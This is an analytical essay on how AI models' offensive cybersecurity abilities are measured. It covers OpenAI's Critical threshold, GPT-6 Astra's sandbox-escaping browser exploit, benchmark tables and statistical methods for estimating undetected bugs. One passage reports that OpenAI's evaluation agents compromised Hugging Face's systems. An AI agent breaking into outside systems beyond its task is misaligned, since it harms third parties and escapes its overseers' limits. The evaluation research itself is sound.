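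How much a discovery shows about a model's ability depends on how closely the bug resembles earlier ones. Knowing that programmers often forget to check a length is ordinary expertise, and it wouldn't count against a human auditor. Carlini and colleagues credit language models' success partly to an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", and they point out that most human researchers also reuse known types of vulnerability. Remembering a specific fix to nearly identical code is also useful, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model can find a bug with no close precedent, such as the one in OpenBSD.

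Researchers could examine this without access to the training data. For each zero-day, they could search older public fixes for the same mistake in related code, then check whether models find bugs with such a match much more often than bugs without one. They could start with CyberGym-E2E because it records the bugs that models miss as well as those they find.

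## OpenAI's use of hardened systems as a risk threshold

Developers also use difficult targets to decide when a model has become dangerous. OpenAI's policy is to add safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of capability. For cybersecurity, the highest level depends on whether the model can break into hardened systems, whose defences make bugs difficult to exploit.

### The Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It can reach Critical in either of two ways:

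1. With tools but no human intervention, it can find unknown vulnerabilities and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels", and it can do this to "many hardened real-world critical systems".
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting development until it has specified which safeguards would be enough.

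OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the first such model, mentions no update and repeats both conditions almost word for word.

The wording leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI doesn't define "hardened" or list the systems it has in mind, and its descriptions of the targets at the two levels differ only by the word "reasonably". In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High models as ones that might develop zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". *Path to Astra* describes Critical models as doing so across "many well-protected systems", so the difference may be the word "many". The framework doesn't say how many, so it's unclear whether a model that can break one browser and one operating system would qualify as Critical.

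The threshold also sets no limit on computing. OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model, using "the best presently-available scaffolds". This suggests large budgets are allowed, and an exploit that cost $1,000 to develop would apparently count the same as one that cost $10 million.

The first condition clearly requires a working exploit, so a model that found hundreds of vulnerabilities in a browser but could exploit none of them would not meet it. The second condition requires a complete attack, but the attack need not use a new vulnerability. The text is less clear about what "all severity levels" adds and whether an exploit counts if the attacker must already have an account on the machine.

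Some of this vagueness is deliberate. An internal group of OpenAI leaders weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. This discretion makes it easier to respond to unexpected evidence, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to every model.

### Models that stayed below it

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High. To rule out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol, it used an internal test called VulnLMP. The model received a scaffold that could follow many lines of investigation at once and the source code of widely used, hardened software. Crashes counted only as leads, and the model had to produce a reproducible result that a separate checking system confirmed.

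According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sustained campaigns for several days and found credible memory bugs. In some cases it gained partial control over the program. It got further than GPT-5.5 on at least one bug, which the older model could only use to cause a crash. However, it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the main obstacles were judging which leads deserved a lot of effort and turning crashes into something useful. The targets included Firefox and Chromium.

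The GPT-5.5 system card, as quoted by the security company MindFort, reaches the same conclusion in nearly the same words. Both models were rated High even though the newer one had come closer to a working attack, because the rating changes only when a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's account of VulnLMP doesn't give the number of campaigns, their cost or a full list of targets. These omissions are significant when the result is a failure. If each campaign had a 3% chance of producing a working exploit, ten independent campaigns would all fail about 74% of the time, which might look reassuring. But attackers who ran a hundred between them would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

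In its framework, OpenAI treats any single attempt to measure a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and it released GPT-5.6 Sol with stronger safeguards partly because of this uncertainty. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, gives the verdict some outside support. It reports "clear limitations against hardened targets", although the model could attack some widely used mobile operating systems and databases.

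Models that OpenAI has not designated Critical can still do damage. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it designated Critical, was not involved, so the agents must have been running on a model without that designation.

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, met its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with restrictions on advanced cybersecurity work.

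OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the strongest evidence. The company's security experts set Astra to work on widely used, hardened software, including a browser and an operating system kernel. Astra received a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and standard research tools. It could search the web and run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the task. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

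After 29 hours, Astra produced a working browser attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. If all 64 subagents ran throughout, the browser attack used about 2,600 hours of subagent time.

Whether Astra did this "without human intervention" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. People noticed that its first success was against a weakened target and told it to continue. This corrected the test and apparently didn't help the model with the attack itself, so I would still count the result as autonomous.

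Astra needed less than 12 hours to write an exploit that gives an ordinary user of the operating system full control of the machine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a chain of several vulnerabilities, whereas its system card says the exploit used one. Either would be serious, though an attacker would first need a way to run programs on the machine.

Neither account names the products or gives the cost of the work. OpenAI says it is withholding product names, configurations and exploit details because some systems may still be unpatched. That is a good reason, but it doesn't seem to explain why OpenAI couldn't publish the number of targets and attempts. The system card mentions "several" evaluations on real targets but gives results for only two, so readers don't know whether Astra failed on others.

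OpenAI no longer uses VulnLMP, the test that had ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no published Astra result on it. There is also no GPT-5.6 Sol result on the expert-supervised test. Because the verdict and the test changed at the same time, some of the apparent jump in capability could come from the new set-up. However, both models were evaluated on several other tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
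|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find known vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit vulnerabilities, all but one of them zero-days | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

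Astra was clearly the stronger attacker. Its lead is much smaller on the one test that consists mainly of finding bugs, although scores there may be near the maximum. Finding bugs alone has little bearing on the threshold, and GPT-5.6 Sol also found bugs in hardened browsers but could not complete an attack.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated this score, because in one case Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ends. Its success rate was 31.5%, and it also found and used two zero-days during the test.

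Irregular's results are the only outside check in the card's section on cyber capabilities, and they complicate OpenAI's conclusion. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

OpenAI doesn't explain how a fully hardened target differs from the hardened browser and kernel that Astra broke. Irregular may use a stricter definition. Astra also had no access to the public internet in Irregular's tests, whereas it could search the web in OpenAI's, and the budgets may have differed. If "hardened" in the framework meant what Irregular means by "fully hardened", Irregular's outside tests would not support calling Astra Critical.

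I still think the designation was reasonable. Two detailed successes are weak evidence for a claim about "many" systems, but the browser and the kernel are very different software, and Irregular found zero-days in several more systems. Waiting for more examples would have meant running the model with weaker protections in the meantime. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product, and a Critical rating advertises the model's power as well as delaying its release.

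On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and judged both to be below Critical. It relied on automated tests, in which GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did worse. Each solved one of the 22 Sandbox Bench challenges. Ranking the models this way is a sensible shortcut, but both judgments depend on OpenAI having judged GPT-5.6 Sol correctly.

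### Ruling a danger in or out

Models must get the same budget, targets and number of attempts to be ranked fairly, but not to be tested against a risk threshold. The threshold depends on whether any serious effort can succeed, because attackers will spend what they can afford and use the best scaffold available to them.

Anthropic's OpenBSD bug was the best result of a thousand runs, so it is a poor measure of the model's average ability. For a risk threshold, however, one working attack on the current version of a browser proves that such attacks are possible, even if the model failed many times first. The failures still matter when estimating the cost of another attack and deciding whether the model can do the same to "many" systems.

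The dispute over how much credit belongs to the scaffold is less important here too, because an attacker doesn't care whether an exploit came from a strong model or from good software around a weaker one. But a better scaffold could push an old model over the threshold after its release, which is a problem for a policy that rates models one at a time. OpenAI promises to reassess its tests as methods improve.

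The threshold's difficulty also changes over time, even if its wording stays the same. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. A model that fails against today's Firefox might have succeeded against the version from a year earlier, so two models tested months apart may not have faced equally difficult tests.

### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute instead tests whether models can carry out whole attacks. It builds simulated networks and asks a model to get from an initial foothold to a final objective. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes two of these simulations. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step break-in to a company's network, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system.

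GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, making it the second model to complete it, after Claude Mythos Preview. No model had completed Cooling Tower by then. The two successes show that GPT-5.5 can finish the simulated attack, but they are much less useful for ranking it against other models, because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

These simulations are closer to the second Critical condition than OpenAI's browser and kernel tests, because the model must plan and carry out a long series of steps. However, the simulated networks have lacked some defences that real organisations use, so completing a simulation does not show that a model can attack a hardened target. A model may also be able to complete one without finding any new vulnerability in widely used software.

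OpenAI's tests on real software include the software's built-in defences and require the model to find new vulnerabilities, but they take place in a lab and stop once the exploit works. Astra did not have to get its attack to a victim, avoid detection or move on to other machines. It may be weak at avoiding detection. In a separate set of short challenges run by Irregular, Astra's average success rate was 100% in vulnerability research and in simulated network attacks, but 52% in evasion. A model that passed both kinds of test would still not have shown that it could carry out a whole attack against an organisation that was trying to stop it.

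## How the choice of target changes what a result says

Depending on the target, the same result can be strong evidence about a model or nearly worthless. This depends mostly on how many findable bugs the target contains and how hard they are to find, and nobody knows either for the best-known targets.

| Case | Earlier searching | Can anyone count the missed bugs? | Help given | Effort reported | Compared with | What the result can support |
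|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Human audits since the 1990s | No | None after the first prompt | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 | Nothing | The model can find a subtle bug |
| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg | Heavy fuzzing, unknown human reading | No | None after the first prompt | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 | Nothing | The model can find bugs that fuzzers miss |
| FreeBSD reruns | Probably little | Only the one known bug | From one function with hints to about 50 files | Varies | Up to eight models | Cheap models can recognise an easy bug |
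| OSS-Fuzz entry points | Continuous fuzzing | No | A chosen entry point | One run each, computation not stated | Two older Claude models | Mythos Preview outperforms the older models |
| Mythos Preview on curl | Fuzzers, people and three AI tools | Partly, from later finds | A list of past vulnerabilities | Not stated | Other tools at other times | This scan missed most of the vulnerabilities present |
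| Mythos Preview on Firefox | Fuzzers and people, little AI | Not yet | Staff helped choose the files | Not stated | Opus 4.6, earlier and in another scaffold | Audits had left many findable bugs |
| CyberGym-E2E | Fuzzers had found the listed bugs | Yes, for one bug per task | None | $10 and 90 minutes per task | Several models | A ranking on bugs that fuzzers can find |
| AI Cyber Challenge | None for the planted bugs | Yes | Sometimes a recent change to search | About 143 hours, $359,000 in total | Seven systems | A ranking of whole systems |
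| GPT-6 Astra on a browser | Heavy, plus strong defences | No | Source code, tools and web search | 41 hours, cost not stated | Nothing on this test | A working attack is possible |

The most cited results are those for OpenBSD, FFmpeg, curl and Firefox, and none of them includes a comparison with a second model searching the same code under the same conditions.

### Two findable bugs or twenty

As an invented example, suppose a strong model finds each findable bug in a program independently with probability 0.3, and a weak model does so with probability 0.05. To judge which model produced a result, we can use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result under one model divided by its probability under the other.

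If the program has two findable bugs, the strong model finds nothing with probability 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.49 and the weak one with probability 0.95<sup>2</sup> = 0.90. An empty result is therefore only 1.8 times as likely with the weak model as with the strong one.

| Bugs in the program | Result | Strong model | Weak model | The result favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Nothing found | 49% | 90% | Weak, 1.8 to 1 |
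| Two | At least one found | 51% | 9.8% | Strong, 5.2 to 1 |
| Twenty | Nothing found | 0.08% | 36% | Weak, about 450 to 1 |
| Twenty | At least one found | 99.9% | 64% | Strong, 1.6 to 1 |
| Two harder bugs (0.03 and 0.005) | Nothing found | 94% | 99% | Weak, 1.05 to 1 |
| Two harder bugs (0.03 and 0.005) | At least one found | 5.9% | 1.0% | Strong, 5.9 to 1 |

If a program has only two bugs left, finding one is good evidence that a model is capable, and finding none is weak evidence that it isn't. The reverse is true if twenty are left. Mythos Preview's scan of curl has been defended on the grounds that finding almost nothing in such a heavily audited program proves little. That defence assumes that curl had very few bugs left.

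The bugs in the first four rows are all equally hard to find, and only their number changes. So an audit can make a later find more impressive by leaving fewer bugs, even if the remaining ones are no harder to find than those it removed. This part of the argument needs evidence that few findable bugs remain, but it doesn't need Anthropic's claim that the remaining bugs are hard. A long history of audits doesn't provide evidence for either.

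The number of bugs a model finds can matter more than whether it finds any. Finding exactly one bug is evidence for a strong model, by 4.4 to 1, if the code contained two, but for a weak model, by about 55 to 1, if it contained twenty. The May scan of curl was much closer to the second case, since it found one vulnerability in code that almost certainly contained about eighteen. But the probabilities in the example describe a model together with its scaffold and the effort spent. A strong model that searches briefly can find as few bugs as a weak one, and nobody has published how long the curl scan ran.

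In May, nobody knew about the other seventeen bugs. Someone who thought the code was equally likely to contain two bugs or twenty would have taken finding none as evidence favouring the weak model by about 2.6 to 1. Uncertainty about the target can therefore make a result weak evidence when it would otherwise have been overwhelming.

Real models also don't find each bug independently. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older models on files with different numbers of vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one, but only 39% in files that contained nine. The models tended to stop after reporting a few. If the chance of finding each bug falls as the number of bugs rises, the ratio of 450 to 1 is too high. Running separate copies of the model on different files, as Anthropic and Mozilla do, should reduce the problem.

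In the last two rows of the table, the bugs are very hard for both models. Finding one would still be good evidence that a model is strong, but the strong model finds nothing 94% of the time and the weak one 99% of the time, so most such tests would give almost no information.

### Difficulty near the model's ability

Educational testers deal with the same problem using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to language models. In their version, a model of ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability

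*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

The information that one answer gives about ability is *a*<sup>2</sup>*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. It is highest when *p* is 50%. At 3%, it is about an eighth of its maximum, so a tester would need eight or nine such questions to learn as much as from one at 50%. At 0.5%, the tester would need about fifty. The same numbers apply to questions that a model answers correctly 97% or 99.5% of the time. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses this measure to skip questions that a model would almost certainly pass or fail.

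A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to zero, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that nearly everyone scores close to the maximum. Both obscure real differences. Fort's first FreeBSD test had a ceiling effect, since all eight models recognised the bug. Semgrep's whole-file tests had a floor effect, since no model fully identified either bug. The OpenBSD function distinguished Fort's eight models better, with answers ranging from a complete analysis to a claim that the code was robust.

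A single famous project is a poor test, even apart from the publicity, because its remaining bugs may be near the ability of one generation of models and far above or below that of another. Nobody can tell in advance. A set of targets ranging from bugs that most models find to bugs that none has yet found can distinguish among weak models with the easier bugs and among strong models with the harder ones. It would also stay useful for longer.

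Hofmann and colleagues give some reason to expect that tests could use far fewer questions. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of 102 models, then gave each new model the questions whose difficulty was closest to its estimated ability. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, this method gave more valid and more stable results than choosing questions at random, while using one-fiftieth as many questions.

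One way to grade bugs by difficulty, which *Program Feature-based Fuzzing Benchmarking* (2025) points towards, is to build programs with features that the tester can adjust. Another is to run one model repeatedly and count how often it finds each bug. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on old versions of 20 open-source projects and scored them against the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Other models found a bug 5% of the time when all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna missed it, and 87% of the time when all nine found it.

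This is also the best direct evidence that bugs that are hard for one language model to find are hard for others. It supports the idea that bugs missed by several AI scans are hard for the next model to find, though these were ordinary bugs in memory-safe languages. It doesn't show whether bugs that are hard for fuzzers to find are also hard for models.

However, tasks can't always be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. Fort also gave more than 25 models a short Java program that appears to put a user's text into a database command. The program puts the user's text between two other entries in a list, removes the first entry, and then reads the second of the two that remain. That entry is a harmless constant, so the code is safe. GPT-OSS-20b got this right, but GPT-OSS-120b, the only model to explain the OpenBSD bug completely, got it wrong. The ranking of these two models on an exam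 with both kinds of task would depend on how many of each it contained.

How two fuzzers rank can depend on which one searched the program first. A fuzzer starts from a set of sample inputs and changes them to reach new code. Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022), in *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, compared fuzzers on one program using samples left over from earlier fuzzing. When the samples came from LibFuzzer, a run of AFL had an 85% chance of covering more code than a run of LibFuzzer. When they came from AFL, AFL's chance was below 1%. Each fuzzer usually did worse than the other when it started from its own samples. The study measured code covered rather than bugs found, but it shows in real tools the same effect as the earlier example with two search methods.

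Estimating difficulty also takes a lot of data. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large groups of people. Few models have searched the same audited code even once. For now, testers could probably sort bugs only into a few rough grades of difficulty.

### Counting bugs that nobody has found

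So far, the number of findable bugs has been an assumption. Biologists face a similar problem when counting animals they can't see. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

Suppose two independent searches of the same program find 30 bugs and 20 bugs, with 6 in common. The first search found 6 of the second search's 20 bugs, or 30%. If those 20 are a fair sample of all the bugs, the first search found about 30% of the total. Its 30 finds then imply that there are about 100 bugs:

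*N* = (30 × 20) / 6 = 100.

This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Chapman's correction, which gives (31 × 21) / 7 − 1 = 92. The two searches found 44 different bugs between them, so roughly 50 remain. Because the estimate depends on only six shared bugs, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from 46 to 138.

The more serious problem is that the searches may favour the same easy bugs. Suppose the program really has 300 bugs, 30 of them easy and 270 hard.

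| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Found by the first search | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Found by the second search | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Expected in common | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

The totals of 30, 20 and 6 are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, but the true number is now three times that. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the easy bugs, which makes both searches look far more complete than they were.

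Results from Paina and colleagues show how large this error can be. On average, 57% of the findings in one run of GPT-5.6 Luna also appeared in another. Under the formula, this overlap implies that each run found 57% of all the bugs. The model's recall was 7.6% when measured against the bugs that maintainers later fixed.

The estimated total number of bugs also depends heavily on which searches we compare. Each Luna run reported about 2,800 findings, and comparing two runs implies about 4,900 bugs across the 20 projects. Comparing one run with the maintainers' 2,457 fixes implies about 36,000. The second figure is probably too high, because some of the model's findings were wrong and because models and maintainers favour different kinds of bug, which makes the overlap smaller than the estimate assumes. Neither figure is a good estimate, but the gap between them is a reason not to measure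 how many bugs remain by running similar models twice.

Software engineers have known about this bias for decades. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's first use in inspections to 1992. In an inspection, several people read the same document for faults. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997) reports a test of the method on requirements documents with a known number of defects, which professionals at NASA had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and it could miss a substantial share of the defects. For larger groups, the paper recommends a version that allows some defects to be easier to find than others.

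Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and proposed correcting the estimates with a factor based on experience. Such a factor would be hard to choose for language models, since the models and their scaffolds change every few months.

*STADS* (2018) applies a related idea to fuzzing by treating undiscovered vulnerabilities as species that a biologist has not yet seen. Most of the information about them comes from species seen only once or twice. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and ten behaviours have each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour is roughly ten in a million. Like Böhme and Falk's results, this estimate applies only to more of the same fuzzing.

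These estimates may be unreliable even for one fuzzer. A fuzzer that learns from its results does not draw inputs at random, and *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025), Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues set out a plan to test twelve estimators of how much code a fuzzer can reach, using artificial programs because the true amount is unknown for large real ones.

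Spring (2023) raises a more basic objection in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, arguing that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited in practice, partly because no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given property. If he is right, the total number of bugs is not a meaningful target. But a tester can still ask how many bugs a particular kind of search could find, which is the number that matters in the two-bug and twenty-bug example.

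In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, each reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together they reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. The paper estimates that its method could reach 302 findings, and explicitly states that this is not an estimate of the true number of vulnerabilities in Pillow.

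### Designs for a fairer test

Freezing one version of a program and giving every model the same budget would make results like those on curl comparable. CyberGym-E2E does both. By contrast, Paina and colleagues froze the code at 1 January 2025 and gave every model the same groups of files and background documents, but the models' budgets differed, and a full run cost from $8 to $1,185.

The ranking in the study depends on whether the tester compares models at the same effort setting or by cost. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had a recall of 16.9%, more than twice that of GPT-5.6 Luna. But Luna at its highest effort reached 17.3% for $131, while Sol's medium run cost $678. Testing each model at several budgets would show both results and need not be expensive, since one run of all 14 configurations in the main comparison cost about $4,500. A worse problem, as with CyberGym, is that models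 trained later may have read about the fixes.

The scaffold can also make every model score near zero. When Paina and colleagues asked one agent to audit a whole project, Claude Sonnet 5 had a recall of 0.6% and Luna 0.9%. Splitting the projects into 740 smaller searches raised recall to about 8% for both. A tester who tried only the first approach might have concluded that neither model could find bugs.

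Examiners can rescore a frozen version as people find more of its bugs. This makes an old failure more informative, as it did for the curl scan. The main drawback is that the process is slow. Maintainers took 18 months to fix the 2,457 bugs in PROBE, and the team estimates that the total will reach between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten years. Since 26 October 2026, Stenberg and curl's other maintainers have handled reports of low and medium severity in public, including those they reject, so outsiders could now build a record of the bugs later found in a given version of curl.

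But later fixes don't cover all the real bugs that models find. In PROBE, at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed, yet a panel of other models judged 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings to be real. People who checked 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both could decide. *Active-SWE* (2026) reports a similar gap, with only 10% to 48% of the valid bugs each model found appearing in the recorded set.

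The answer key also contains mistakes. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their reference bugs by hand and rejected 12. Scoring against bugs found later can favour particular models too. AI tools helped find nearly all of curl's June vulnerabilities, so a model that resembles those tools would probably score well on those bugs.

Testing the same models on both audited and little-audited code would address Anthropic's claim more directly. If Mythos Preview beats an older model by about the same margin on both, we learn little extra about its ability from the long audits. If its lead is much larger on audited code, that supports the idea that the remaining bugs are hard for language models too. None of the evaluations in the opening table makes this comparison. The OSS-Fuzz comparison by Carlini and colleagues comes closest, and would need only a second set of entry points from projects outside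 OSS-Fuzz.

Running the same test on a less audited project for comparison would roughly double the cost. The main difficulty is finding a fair match, because heavily audited projects also tend to be older, larger and better maintained. Comparing more and less audited files within one project would help, but fuzzing is the only auditing method that leaves good records of which code it covered.

Including patched versions takes little work when the bug is already known, and it exposes models that report a vulnerability whatever the code contains. Fort's repeat of the FreeBSD test and CyberGym's automatic check both use patched versions. A patched program can still contain other bugs, as some of CyberGym's did, so the examiner has to check whether the model reported the repaired bug, not just whether it reported something. The test also needs to include ordinary safe code.

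Publishing the results of the whole search campaign takes little effort, and leaving them out can undermine an otherwise impressive result. In the invented program with two very hard bugs, a find favoured the strong model by 5.9 to 1. If a developer searches 100 such programs and announces only that it found something, the chance of at least one find is 99.8% with the strong model and 63% with the weak one, so the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. A reader who sees only the one successful program would take it for much stronger evidence than it is.

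The number of runs matters for the same reason. Five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 in PROBE together reached 26.7% recall, higher than the best single run of any model, and cost about $820 in total. Developers can't describe unpatched vulnerabilities, but they can publish how many programs they searched, how many runs they made, what they spent and how many reports were false. Outsiders would still have to trust those figures unless developers registered their plans in advance or let someone inspect the logs.

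None of the cases in the table has a human baseline, in which auditors get the same code and budget as the model. This is the most obvious omission and would be the most expensive to add. If $20,000 pays for three weeks of a good auditor's time, ten auditors would cost $200,000, and they would still vary a lot in skill and knowledge of the project. Auditors who know they are in a contest may also search differently from those doing a routine review.

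Maintainers' fixes are an easily obtained substitute for a proper baseline, and they suggest what one might reveal. Wrong calculations or comparisons made up about 19% of the models' findings in PROBE but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle a supported type of input made up 8% of the models' findings and 18% of the fixes. But many of the bugs that maintainers fixed were probably found through ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show what auditors would have found by reading the code.

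Hiring at least four auditors to work separately would also let us estimate how many bugs they all missed, but the minimum of four is based on NASA documents that contained a few dozen defects at most.
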